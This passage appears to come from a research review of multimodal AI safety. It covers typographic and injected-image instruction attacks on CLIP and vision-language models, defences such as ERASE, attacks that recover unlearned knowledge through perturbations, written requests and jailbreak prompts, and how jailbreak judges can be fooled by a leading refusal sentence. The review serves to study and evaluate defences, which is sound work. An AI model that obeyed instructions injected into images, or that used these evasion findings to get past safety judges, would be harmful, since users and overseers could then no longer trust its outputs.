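| July 2026 method | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 81.0 |

Liu and colleagues report that the new method beats the rebuilt version of Dyslexify by an average of 6.1 points. Its average lead over the published version is about 4.6 points on the three sets where both have scores. Results vary more between individual models, and with ViT-L the published Dyslexify is ahead by 2.1 points on RTA-100 and 7.5 on PAINT. ViT-L also still reads a good deal of text under the new method, choosing the written word over the object in 31% of the Materzyńska pictures, down from 48%.

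### What the edit does inside a vision-language model

Liu and colleagues applied their method to the vision encoders of seven current vision-language models. These models often have no class token, so the researchers scored the heads using the first patch, in the top left corner, instead. They then set the reading heads' output to zero for every patch.

The test questions came from RIO-Bench, introduced in *Read or Ignore?*. Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) created it because they thought earlier tests rewarded models for ignoring text altogether. Many real tasks require both recognising objects and reading text. A driving system, for example, has to recognise pedestrians and read traffic signs. A model should therefore decide from the context whether the text in a picture matters. Waseda and colleagues found that neither strong models nor existing defences managed to both resist misleading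 text and read well.

Liu and colleagues tested seven models on the part of RIO-Bench in which the model has to ignore the text and answer a multiple-choice question about an object. The gains were small, although the abstract describes them as "substantial gains". Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, by 0.01 points for InternVL3.5-14B, and from 44.4% to 46.1% for Gemma3-4B, which improved the most. The same method had added between 8 and 36 points when CLIP classified labelled photographs.

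Several differences could explain the gap. The top left patch may be a poor substitute for a class token. The edit covers only the last fifth of the layers, and the patches may already encode the writing before that point. A large language model can also use the question and the rest of the picture to work out that a label is irrelevant, which would leave fewer errors for the edit to correct. Results for CLIP as a classifier are therefore weak evidence of how well the same kind of edit will protect a larger model built on it.

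The edit changed accuracy on clean pictures by −0.3 to +0.6 points. Liu and colleagues do not report separate results for questions that require reading, so they leave open the question RIO-Bench was designed to test.

### Reading only when it helps

If a permanent edit either leaves too much reading or removes too much, a model could instead suppress text only on some pictures. In a follow-up from November, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, mute a reading head only when it is unusually active. They first run the encoder on pictures without text and record the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the size $\varphi_i$ of each head's contribution to the class token. For a new picture $x$, the head goes off if

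$$\frac{\varphi_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} > \theta$$

where $\theta$ is a chosen threshold. Pictures without text then pass through almost unchanged, and Liu and colleagues report nearly no loss of accuracy on clean data. The rule detects text, though, and has no way of telling whether the text is misleading. A road sign that the user wants to read would probably trigger it as surely as a false label would. An attacker might also look for writing that is legible enough to mislead the encoder but too faint to cross the threshold.

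*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that receives an instruction along with the image and represents either the object or the text accordingly. An instruction to ignore text made it more resistant to false written labels. The encoder keeps its ability to read, but the method only helps when someone knows in advance whether a task needs the object or the text.

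Some evidence suggests that larger language models learn to make this choice themselves. *SCAM* reports that labels mislead LLaVA and Gemma3 less when their language models are larger, and that the larger models also read better. It notes a contrary result from Kimura and colleagues (2024), who found that models that read better were more susceptible. But they studied written instructions that divert a model from its task, whereas *SCAM* studies labels. Both findings could be right, because a capable model may recognise that a label is irrelevant and still follow an instruction it can read.

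### From labels to written requests

Resistance to labels therefore doesn't show resistance to requests. Weakening the text may be enough for an object to outweigh its label, but a request such as those in FigStep has no object beside it to outweigh the text. It also contains many words, and a language model can often guess a missing one from the others.

An encoder that could not read would also stop written requests. In *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), requests written in letters 6 pixels high succeeded between 0.3% and 24% of the time, depending on the model. Success rose quickly up to 10–12 pixels and then levelled off. It was also higher when the picture's vector lay closer to the vector of the same request as typed text. The experiment suggests that legibility matters a great deal. It does not show that closeness itself makes a request succeed, because larger letters are easier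 to read and also bring the two vectors closer. Existing edits to encoders leave much of the writing legible, and neither Dyslexify nor the July method was tested on written requests.

Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Erase the Injected Region*, published a defence against written instructions in October that does not try to stop the model from reading. They consider a user who asks an ordinary question about a picture into which somebody else has inserted an instruction. Their method, ERASE, trains the model to answer as though the instruction were absent:

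1. Take a picture with an inserted block of text and make a copy in which the block is blank. The copy keeps the same size and layout.
2. Give the picture with the inserted text to the model in training, along with the user's question, and let it write an answer.
3. Give the blank copy to a frozen version of the original model. At each point in the answer, record the probability it assigns to every possible next word.
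4. Adjust the model in training so that its own probabilities match.

With $\pi_0$ for the frozen model, $\pi_\theta$ for the one in training, $x$ for the attacked input, $\bar{x}$ for the blank version and $y_{<t}$ for the answer so far, the loss at each step is

$$\ell_t = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid \bar{x}, y_{<t})\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The frozen model serves much the same purpose as a retain-only model does for other kinds of erasure, but is much easier to obtain. The trained model receives the whole image and needs no information about where the text is.

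Hong and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni on 1,000 pictures. In the first test, the inserted text was an instruction to reply with a random string of letters. In the second, it was one of 75 varied instructions, such as a request to reply in Portuguese. The table shows accuracy on the user's question and the share of replies that at least partly followed the inserted instruction, both in percent.

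| Model and test | Accuracy, clean picture, no defence | Accuracy, inserted text, no defence | Accuracy, inserted text, ERASE | Followed, no defence | Followed, ERASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, random string | 51.7 | 42.6 | 54.1 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| 3B, varied | 51.7 | 39.7 | 51.5 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| 7B, random string | 59.3 | 46.6 | 59.7 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| 7B, varied | 59.3 | 46.0 | 58.2 | 20.4 | 0.1 |

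Inserted text lowered the undefended models' accuracy by 9 to 13 points, even though they seldom followed it. ERASE removed nearly all of that loss. Another defence, SecOPD, blocked the attacks almost as completely and was only 1 to 2.5 points less accurate than ERASE with inserted text, so the blank copy is a modest improvement on existing training methods.

ERASE also preserves reading far better than Dyslexify does. With ERASE, the 3B model's score on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, fell from 81.9% to 79.1%, a loss of about 3 points, compared with as much as 30 for Dyslexify. The papers used different models and reading tests, but those differences don't easily explain so large a gap.

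Hong and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defence, and their pictures make the task easier than it might be in use. In both training and testing, the inserted text always sits in a separate block beside the picture, so the model may have learned to ignore such blocks regardless of their content. OCRBench would not reveal this unless its pictures had similar blocks. Putting a useful caption in the block and asking about it would show whether the model ignores only instructions or everything placed there. Text on the object itself would be harder to handle, because blanking it for the training copy could also remove part of what the user asked about.

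## Whether erasure holds on unfamiliar images

Erasure can also fail on images that nobody has tampered with. Suppose a developer uses a set of photographs to erase beagles from a model. A user might then upload a new picture of one of the same dogs, a photograph from a collection with different scenes and objects, or a pencil drawing. Researchers have tested new pictures of the same subject fairly carefully and images from other collections in a few cases, but they have hardly tested new styles.

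### Another picture of the same subject

*Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (Patil, Sung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLaVA-1.5 would give a deleted answer when the picture changed but the right answer stayed the same. Its benchmark, UnLOK-VQA, has 500 photographs, each with a question that requires knowledge from outside the picture. LLaVA had learned the answers in its original training, whereas many other unlearning tests first teach a model invented facts.

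For each question, they deleted the answer by making a small change to one layer of the language model. They then asked the question again with a "rephrased" image, at one of three levels of difficulty:

- Easy images are copies of the original photograph with scattered black and white specks.
- Medium images are copies in which a program has repainted one object that has no bearing on the question.
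- Hard images are completely new. LLaVA describes the original in detail, and an image generator draws a picture from the description in which the answer still holds.

Human annotators judged that 79% of the hard images kept the right answer before filtering. After the researchers removed unsuitable images, the figure in a second check was 100% for the hard images and 91% for the medium images.

The attacker collects a set of candidate answers $C_i$ for each question and succeeds if the right answer $a_i$ is among them. With $N$ questions and $B$ candidates per question, the success rate is

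$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i \in C_i]$$

Patil and colleagues allowed 20 candidates because an attacker may be able to check several guesses or act on all of them. Their rates, shown in the table as percentages, are therefore higher than they would be with a single candidate.

| Method | What the edit trains the model to do | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard, with a jailbreak prompt |
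|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact erasure | Make the answer less probable | 29.6 | 27.9 | 32.0 | 45.5 |
| Empty response | Say "I don't know" or similar | 64.5 | 63.1 | 68.2 | 78.9 |
| Error injection | Give a false answer | 36.0 | 34.9 | 36.6 | 48.5 |
| Maximum entropy | Stay uncertain about the next word in chosen layers | 25.1 | 25.5 | 30.4 | 43.1 |
| Head projection | Keep the answer out of the likeliest words in chosen layers | 6.2 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 15.7 |
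| Fact erasure with reworded questions | Make the answer less probable for several wordings | 10.3 | 9.8 | 20.3 | 32.2 |

For the first five methods, the hard images raised the success rate by at most 5.3 points over a speckled copy of the original, though Patil and colleagues describe them as significantly more effective. When an edit fails on a speckled copy of its own photograph, the cause is probably not that the picture is unfamiliar. Twenty guesses may recover an answer that the edit made less likely but did not rule out. Running the same 20 guesses on the original photograph would show how much the change of picture adds, but the published tables don't include that test.

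Unfamiliarity mattered more in two cases. Adding reworded questions to the training cut the success rate by about two-thirds on speckled images but by only about a third on new ones. When the researchers applied head projection to the connector, the success rate was 21.2% on speckled images and 40.6% on new ones, compared with less than 10% at every level when they applied it to the language model. They suggest that the connector handles visual input before the model has combined it with its knowledge. An edit there may therefore depend more on how one particular photograph looks.

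They also added rephrased images to the training, but this helped only when the test images were of the same kind, whereas training on reworded questions helped with every kind of rewording. If an edit needs difficult inputs in its training to be robust, a developer may therefore have to choose the training images carefully. Specks and noise are easy to add, but they may do little to make the erasure hold on drawings.

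### The same test on invented people

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues ran an image-rephrasing test on ten unlearning methods, using invented people. Their score is one minus the share of answers meant to be forgotten that the model gives, so a higher score means more resistance. The model with no unlearning scored 0.688 and the retain-only model 0.667. Nine methods scored between 0.747 and 0.863. The tenth, gradient ascent, scored 1.000 but also destroyed most of the model's other abilities.

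The retain-only model gave a third of the "forgotten" answers although it had never seen them, presumably by guessing. The model that had learned all the facts did no better, so the test barely detected the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove. The nine methods made correct answers rarer with changed pictures, which suggests that their effect extends beyond the exact photographs used for the edit but does not show that they removed the facts. A score above the retain-only model's means the edited model answers correctly less often than a model that knows nothing about these people.

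Even the comparison with the reference models is uncertain. The scores of all ten unlearned models correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 300, but the score of the model with no unlearning doesn't. It fits 33 out of 48, so Chen and colleagues may have tested the reference models on a much smaller set. If so, the two reference models differ by a single answer. The published results also combine the difficulty levels, so they can't show whether resistance falls as the pictures become less familiar.

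### Another collection of images

A concept such as violence has no single subject to photograph again, so the question is whether an edit made with one collection of images works on another. Yousaf and colleagues built NSFW-Caps to test this for Safe-CLIP and for their own SafeR-CLIP, which redirects each unsafe item to its closest safe match. Both models learned from ViSU, whose safe photographs come from COCO. The new benchmark has 1,000 sets of a safe caption, a safe photograph, an unsafe caption and an unsafe image, made in four steps:

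1. Take captioned photographs from NoCaps, a collection that mostly shows objects that are rare or absent in COCO.
2. Have a language model add an unsafe detail to each caption and leave the rest alone. In one example, a handgun appears next to a vase of flowers on a table.
3. Have an image generator tuned on unsafe content draw each new caption. This gave about 4,500 pairs.
4. Discard images that two detectors do not find unsafe, then keep the pairs whose safe and unsafe captions are most alike.

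Safe captions are much closer to their unsafe counterparts than in ViSU, with an average similarity of 0.81 compared with 0.62.

The table shows the percentage of searches in which the right item came first. Each cell gives the result on ViSU, then on NSFW-Caps.

| Model | Safe caption finds its photograph | Unsafe caption finds the safe photograph | Unsafe image finds the safe caption |
|---|---|---|---|
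| CLIP | 36.8 / 69.6 | 2.8 / 3.8 | 5.5 / 7.9 |
| Safe-CLIP | 49.1 / 76.6 | 14.5 / 35.4 | 23.8 / 47.1 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 52.0 / 81.8 | 27.9 / 79.5 | 24.6 / 72.3 |

Both edited models scored higher on the unfamiliar images, but this does not mean that their edits work better there, because NSFW-Caps is an easier test. It has only 1,000 items to choose from, compared with 5,000 in ViSU's test set, which is why even the original CLIP nearly doubled its score on harmless captions. Its pairs are also closely matched, so a model only has to ignore the gun to find the vase of flowers, whereas many of ViSU's pairs have little in common.

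The results show that both edits apply to objects outside their training data. They are weaker evidence that SafeR-CLIP generalises better than Safe-CLIP, because SafeR-CLIP is trained to map unsafe content to its closest safe match, which is also what earns a high score on NSFW-Caps.

Yousaf and colleagues call the shift slight, and the unsafe images are indeed still synthetic and cover the same 20 categories. The edits also worked fairly well on real photographs, which are a larger change. With unsafe images from SMID as queries, the share of unsafe results fell from 96.3% with the original CLIP to 14.2% with Safe-CLIP and 3.1% with SafeR-CLIP. With NudeNet images, it fell from 94.1% to 13.0% and 10.7%, respectively.

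Protection was weaker when the query was an unsafe caption and the NudeNet images were among the possible results. Safe-CLIP then returned an unsafe image 43.1% of the time and SafeR-CLIP 27.0%. Poppi and colleagues had found the opposite for Safe-CLIP, where caption queries returned fewer unsafe results than image queries. Both groups describe the same procedure, so it is unclear which type of query gets weaker protection. Other researchers will be able to repeat only part of the NSFW-Caps test, because Yousaf and colleagues plan to release the unsafe captions but not the unsafe images.

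### Odd scenes and other styles

A beagle in thick fog or in a pencil sketch differs from the training photographs in more than its source. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, audited 22 vision-language models in April on three kinds of difficult image:

- Some images have misleading labels, either on real objects or added by computer.
- Others come from ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that standard classifiers get badly wrong and people recognise about 90% of the time.
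- The rest are generated pictures of ten kinds of animal in odd scenes, such as green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day. A search program kept the scenes that misled a classifier most often, so these are harder than the pictures an ordinary user would supply.

CLIP named the animal in only 38% of the odd scenes. SigLIP2, a newer model of the same type, did best in nearly every test. BLIP2, which connects an image encoder to a language model, was less sensitive to added text when marking out an object, but it did poorly on ImageNet-A and the odd scenes.

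Surprisingly, versions of CLIP trained to resist adversarial perturbations were less accurate than ordinary CLIP on most of the difficult images, scoring 34% on ImageNet-A and 32% on RTA-100, the set of photographs with real labels. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced these models were smoother than those for ordinary CLIP, but writing in the picture still had a strong effect.

None of these models had a concept erased, so the audit is only indirect evidence about erasure. It does weaken the proposal to protect an edit by training the model to resist perturbations. Four of the six perturbation-resistant models used FARE, the method that Croce and colleagues applied to CLIP. Even if such training helped an edit hold on perturbed photographs of beagles, the audit gives no reason to expect the edit to hold when the beagle is in fog or has a label on its collar.

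The audit also shows why a test of erasure on unfamiliar images needs the original model as a baseline. If the original CLIP does not recognise a beagle in fog, the edited model's failure to name it cannot be attributed to the edit. Researchers should therefore count only the pictures that the original model gets right.

Jia and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare ordinary and difficult images, and found that the difficult ones activated features that are rarely active on ordinary photographs. An operator who used only clear photographs of beagles to choose which features to switch off could therefore miss some that respond to unusual photographs of beagles, though the audit did not test this.

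A brief literature search found no experiment that tests an erased model on sketches or paintings of the erased concept, though one may exist. The sketches in SafeR-CLIP's tests showed only harmless things. The closest result for image generators is in *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023), which trained a small add-on to erase "cat" from the standard Stable Diffusion and then applied it, unchanged, to models other people had derived from Stable Diffusion. In the published examples, the cats vanished or turned into people, often with cat ears. The ears may have survived because these models link "cat ears" with people more than with cats. Selected examples cannot give a failure rate, but these suggest that an edit can carry over to another model without removing every part of the concept.

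Researchers could easily test directly whether erasure in CLIP holds on unfamiliar images. ImageNet-Sketch has drawings of the same classes as ImageNet, including beagles, so they could erase a class using photographs and then measure accuracy on the drawings.

### Harmless lookalikes

An edit can also remove more than its target. A model edited to stop recognising beagles may also stop recognising basset hounds, and this risk grows as the edit suppresses a wider range of unusual beagle pictures. Patil and colleagues therefore measure damage to other knowledge alongside the attack success rate. Both measures are needed because attacks would never succeed against a model that answered nothing, and leaving a model unedited would do no damage.

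To measure damage near the target, the researchers generated lookalike pictures in which the same question has a different answer. The easier ones share only the question with the original photograph, while the harder ones also copy the rest of the scene. After fact erasure, accuracy fell by 0.1% on random questions but by 5.9% on lookalikes. Maximum entropy did worse, with a drop of 6.0% on the easier lookalikes and 18.0% on the harder ones. Testing only random questions would have missed most of this damage.

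Resisting attack did not always mean losing much accuracy on lookalikes. Head projection leaked the least when tested with rephrased images, and it lowered accuracy on lookalikes by only 0.7%. Patil and colleagues note that it is more sensitive to its settings than fact erasure is, so other developers may find that result hard to match.

Image generators show larger side effects. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods with 5,056 prompts about everyday objects, such as "car" or "small red metallic car". The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a CLIP classifier found the named object. For erased concepts, including variants such as "red car", lower is better.

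| Model | Erased concepts | Concepts to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 30.0 | 66.9 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 |
| SPM (the one-dimensional adapter) | 34.4 | 53.3 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 |

With every method, the edited model still drew the erased concept in at least 23% of cases, and its score on concepts it should have kept fell by at least 25 points. The drop was largest for concepts closest to the target. For example, erasing "red car" also affected "red bus". Yet when the same methods erased a broad category such as "vehicle", the models still drew its members, such as cars, more than 80% of the time. These tests used text prompts, so they don't show how the edited models would respond to pictures of lookalikes.

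When the target is an artistic style, its boundaries are harder to define. *Erasing More Than Intended* (2025) found that erasing Degas clearly changed how a model imitated Mary Cassatt, a painter with a related style. A developer removing one artist's style on request would not want to alter another's, but much of what the model has learned about the two styles may overlap.

The choice of lookalikes can make an edit seem more precise than it is. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) illustrates its method with pictures in which guns disappear but cameras and umbrellas remain, and with a model that no longer draws a tench but still draws dolphins and whales. A toy pistol and a carp would be harder tests. When the test image is unfamiliar, the lookalike should be unfamiliar in the same way. If a model edited to forget beagles fails to name a sketch of one but correctly names a sketch of a basset hound,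 the erasure probably extends to sketches. If it fails on both, the edit may have removed too much, or the model may be poor at sketches. Testing the original model on the same sketches would help to tell which.

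## What a successful recovery proves

Comparing an edited model with the original shows what the edit changed, but not whether an answer that returns under attack was still stored in the edited model. An optimised image can force an answer that was never stored in the model, so a thorough edit may look like a failure. An edit can also damage a model so badly that it answers nothing, and so seems to resist every attack. Avoiding both errors takes further comparisons and a judge that people have checked.

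### Answers that come from the attack

An attacker can make a vision-language model report things that are plainly not in the picture. In an example from *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), a small perturbation leads a model to describe a military tank as an ambulance. The attack in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) makes models report content the attacker chooses by changing each colour value by at most 4 levels, a third of the limit in the SUA tests. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025) presents an attack that aims to dictate the exact words of the reply. Ordinary gradient steps failed to do this on LLaVA, so the researchers devised a different search. An attacker might dictate a forgotten address in the same way.

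Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, estimated how much information an attack on a text-only model can carry. They examined an earlier attack that places one optimised string of 100 tokens, or word pieces, before every question. It had raised an unlearned model's score on a four-choice biology test to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can hold

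$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

Naming the right option for 55% of about 1,300 questions takes slightly less:

$$1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}$$

An image can hold far more information. LLaVA-1.5 receives 336 by 336 pixels with three colour values each, and a limit of 12 levels in either direction leaves 25 possible settings per value, or about 1.6 million bits in total. This is an upper bound, because the vision encoder discards much of what it receives. An attack that has room for the answers also doesn't necessarily contain them. The earlier researchers fitted their string on fewer than ten questions, so it probably doesn't contain the answers to the rest.

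Feng and colleagues therefore tested this directly. They trained a small Llama model on the biology questions until it had memorised them, then used it to fit a string on seven of those questions. When they placed the string before the questions they gave to an ordinary copy of Llama without that training, the copy's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

They take this as evidence that the string injected knowledge, but it may instead have made the model better at multiple-choice tests. In another experiment, an unlearned model given an optimised string scored 53.9% when the researchers took the answer letter it rated most likely, but only 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. Either way, the ordinary copy of Llama had not been through unlearning, so a model can gain 14 points under attack without having hidden knowledge.

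Separate test examples, like those in the SUA study, offer protection only if they are independent of the ones the attacker used. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) states this condition for a test that retrains the model on some of the forgotten facts. If a model never learned any of the facts, retraining it on some of them must not raise its accuracy on the others.

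Feng and colleagues found a benchmark that fails this condition. They took Phi-1.5, a language model that predates the benchmark's fictional authors, and trained it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of those authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions about the other authors, probably because the questions share patterns that help a model guess. Running the same attack on a retain-only model shows how much of a recovery such guessing could explain.

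### The same attack on a model that never learned the facts

Chen and colleagues published this comparison in *Open-MMUnlearning*, their audit of October 2026. They taught a model the profiles of MLLMU-Bench's invented people, then used ten methods to make it forget 10% of them. They tried 150 combinations of settings and, before running the attacks, kept the version of each method with the best average of forgetting and remaining abilities.

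Five tests change the input: the question without its picture, a written request in the style of FigStep, jailbreak prompts, a rephrased image and the SUA perturbation. The resistance score is the average of three measures of forgetting for the test without the picture, and one minus the attack's success rate for the others. The target is the retain-only model's score rather than 1, because a model that never learned the facts will still guess some of them correctly.

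The table converts the scores for SUA and written requests back into success rates, in percent, and shows how far each rate is from the retain-only model's, in percentage points. The last column is the score for remaining abilities, from 0 to 1. Among the methods, RMU pushes the activations for forgotten examples towards a random vector, MANU removes neurons, MIP-Editor edits chains of neurons, and KL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions on the retain set.

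| Model | SUA | Compared with retain-only | Written requests | Compared with retain-only | Remaining abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70.8 | +14.6 | 14 | +7 | 0.421 |
| Retain-only | 56.2 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0.444 |
| RMU | 70.8 | +14.6 | 11 | +4 | 0.428 |
| MANU | 70.8 | +14.6 | 15 | +8 | 0.439 |
| KL | 66.7 | +10.4 | 12 | +5 | 0.391 |
| MIP-Editor | 66.7 | +10.4 | 11 | +4 | 0.451 |
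| SMFA | 66.7 | +10.4 | 15 | +8 | 0.148 |
| NPO | 54.2 | −2.1 | 21 | +14 | 0.382 |
| UNDIAL | 52.1 | −4.2 | 8 | +1 | 0.454 |
| MMUnlearner | 41.7 | −14.6 | 17 | +10 | 0.411 |
| Gradient difference | 35.4 | −20.8 | 10 | +3 | 0.400 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | −56.2 | 0 | −7 | 0.066 |

The retain-only model's resistance to SUA is 0.438, so the attack "recovered" 56.2% of facts that the model had never learned. On the RMU model, the attack recovered 70.8% of the forgotten answers, but only the 14.6 points above the retain-only rate suggest that the facts were still in the model. Without the retain-only control, a researcher might have concluded that all of them were, because the rate before unlearning was also 70.8%.

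One way to express the result is as a share of the difference that learning the facts made in the first place. With $a_u$ for the unlearned model's success rate, $a_r$ for the retain-only model's and $a_f$ for that of the model with no unlearning, the share is

$$S = \frac{a_u - a_r}{a_f - a_r}$$

RMU's share is 1, so by this measure the edit removed nothing that SUA could detect. KL's share is 0.71 and MMUnlearner's is −1. A model that does clearly worse than guessing may still have some trace of the answers it avoids, so a negative share doesn't show especially deep deletion.

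These differences are too small to support a firm ranking. Every score in the SUA column corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 48, so the test probably had 48 examples. If so, RMU's model gave 34 right answers, the retain-only model 27 and MMUnlearner's 20. The standard error of a difference is then about 10 percentage points, so the seven-answer gap between the retain-only model and each of the other two could easily be chance.

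It is also unclear why the retain-only model's rate is so high. The questions may be easy to guess, or the perturbation may push any model towards common answers. The audit does not report accuracy on the same 48 examples without the attack, which would help distinguish these explanations. If the retain-only model already guessed half of them from clean photographs, SUA barely affected it. The same doubt applies to the original SUA study, which had no retain-only control.

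The correction matters for written requests as well. NPO's success rate of 21% is three times the control's. The scores are all whole percentages, so there were probably 100 questions. With that many, a gap of 14 points is hard to attribute to chance, although NPO is the most extreme of ten methods, which makes a large gap more likely. But the model with no unlearning gave only 14% of the answers, and NPO can't have added facts to it, so some of NPO's excess must come from chance or from a change in how the model answers this kind of picture. NPO also did slightly better than the control against SUA, so a developer who ran only one of the two tests would have judged it very differently depending on which one they ran.

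### Models that resist because they no longer answer

Gradient ascent has the highest overall robustness score in the audit, 0.881, compared with 0.776 for the retain-only model, but its score for remaining abilities is 0.066. The edited model got nothing right on six of seven general benchmarks, and it filled in 0.11% of the blanks about people it was supposed to remember. In all four pairs of published examples, it left out both the answer it was meant to forget and the one it should have kept, often producing repetitive text instead.

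Chen and colleagues point out that the gradient ascent model's robustness may partly reflect a general inability to answer. Their overall score understates this problem because it is a plain average of forgetting, remaining abilities and robustness, which gives gradient ascent 0.574. A geometric mean, which falls much further when one component is near zero, would give gradient ascent 0.36 and gradient difference 0.62.

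SMFA shows that even a separate score for remaining abilities can mislead. Its model scored zero on the same six benchmarks, and its robustness score was the second highest among the ten methods. Yet the model still filled in 18.6% of the blanks about one group of people it was meant to remember, compared with 8.0% for the model with no unlearning, and it gave two-thirds of the forgotten answers under SUA. A collapse on general benchmarks therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped answering the kind of question used in the attack. The best check is to run the same attack with questions the model should still answer. If it fails to answer those too, its resistance is weak evidence of erasure.

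### How much there was to forget

A more basic weakness of the audit, already visible with written requests, is that there was little knowledge to remove or restore. On the fill-in-the-blank questions, the model that had learned all the facts scored 13.54% and the retain-only model scored 12.50%, a difference of one answer out of 96. On a second set of questions about the same people, the model that had learned the facts scored lower than the retain-only model, 11.46% to 13.54%. It also did worse on that set's multiple-choice questions, 27.4% to 40.4%.

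Training on the facts did make the right answers more probable, though. The model that had learned the facts gave the right answers an average probability of 0.499, compared with 0.254 for the retain-only model, but it did not produce them more often.

Chen and colleagues also tested the measures. They trained one group of LLaVA-1.5 models on data that included the target facts and another on data that didn't, then checked how well each measure distinguished the two groups. Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen model from the first group shows more evidence of knowledge than one from the second, so 0.5 is chance level. Fill-in-the-blank accuracy scored 0.626, multiple-choice accuracy 0.604 and answer probability 0.924. The best measure, at 0.991, compares a model's answer probabilities with those of a retain-only model.

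Attack tests usually count correct answers, the kind of measure that separated the two groups poorly. Comparing answer probabilities under attack would be more sensitive, but SUA works by raising those same probabilities. The comparison would therefore be fair only on examples not used to fit the attack, and only if the same attack were also run on a retain-only model.

A different scoring problem affects the audit's membership tests, which use a model's probabilities to infer whether an example was in its training data. The audit gives the best score to a model on which such a test does no better than guessing, rather than to one that behaves like the retain-only model. Under this rule, the model that had learned everything scored 0.812 on average, slightly above the 0.799 of the retain-only model, which lacks the facts.

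The audit is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the ten methods removed the facts. A clearer test would start with facts that are demonstrably in the model, like those in Gu and colleagues' study.

### Controls for image generators

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used a control that takes less compute than a retain-only image generator. They gave the original Stable Diffusion matched prompts, such as one for a cat in a scene and another for a dog in the same scene, and used sparse autoencoders to find features that responded to the cat. They picked 30 whose response had weakened after the edit. While the edited model was generating an image, they added the original model's values for these features to the edited model's activations. As a control, they added the same values to 30 randomly chosen features.

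Across 67 combinations of concept and erasure method, the chosen features brought the concept back in 40% of pictures on average and random features in 2%. The random features serve as a control, showing that recovery depends on which features are chosen and not just on disturbing the model. This doesn't show that the edited model had kept the concept, because the added values came from the original model and could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. Shi and colleagues leave open how much the edited models retained. Adding the same values to a generator that had never learned the concept would be a better control.

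Their follow-up tests also show that a recovery rate can easily be too high. Earlier results on the test scenes had influenced part of the main experiment's design, and in that experiment cats erased with Unified Concept Editing returned in 76% of pictures. When the researchers fixed the procedure before generating new pictures, cats returned in 7 of 48 (15%), and in none of 48 when they used random features instead.

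The detector also sometimes mistook cat fur for a cat, so three people judged a sample of pictures. They found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 pictures with the chosen features and 1 of 20 with random ones.

### How often the judge is wrong

Judging is harder still when the target is harmful advice, because there is no single right answer to look for. Balaji and colleagues checked their two automatic judges against three annotators, who all read the same 175 replies without knowing which model had written each one or how the judges had scored it. A majority of annotators called 83 replies unsafe and 78 safe. They split three ways on 12, and the other 2 were impossible to judge. Unlearning lowered the share of unsafe replies by about 36 percentage points however the researchers treated the 12 disputed replies, so the effect was clearly real.

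A judge's precision is the share of the replies it flags that people also consider unsafe, and its recall is the share of all unsafe replies that it flags. LlamaGuard, the safety classifier, had 90% precision and 51% recall, so it was usually right when it flagged a reply but missed about half of the unsafe ones. The search for refusal phrases had 69% precision and 72% recall.

These rates may come from a larger set of labels than the shared one. Nearly half of the shared replies were unsafe, but the rates, together with the published error rates, fit a sample in which about a third were unsafe.

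LlamaGuard did much worse on unlearned models, where it missed 74% of unsafe replies. Balaji and colleagues explain that these models often comply in partial or subtle ways. In one published example, the request was framed as research for a crime novel. LlamaGuard classified the reply as safe, but all three annotators judged it unsafe. The 74% figure is probably based on few examples, because most replies after unlearning were safe.

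The phrase search counts even broken text as a successful attack. It can also count a harmful reply as a refusal if the reply includes a warning, because its list contains ordinary words such as "illegal" and "dangerous".

Studies of text-only attacks show that judges can err in either direction. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human labels for 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task detected 97% of the harmful replies but flagged too many harmless ones, while three general language models used as judges detected between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies. Adding one sentence of refusal before a harmful reply changed these models' verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases. This matters for unlearning because many methods train the model to begin with a refusal, and a reply that refuses and then helps anyway could fool both a language model judge and a phrase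 search.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found the opposite error: language models acting as judges overstated the success of attacks. On 6,442 replies that people had checked, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. A developer can't assume that an automatic judge errs on the side of caution.

### Reading a reported 0%

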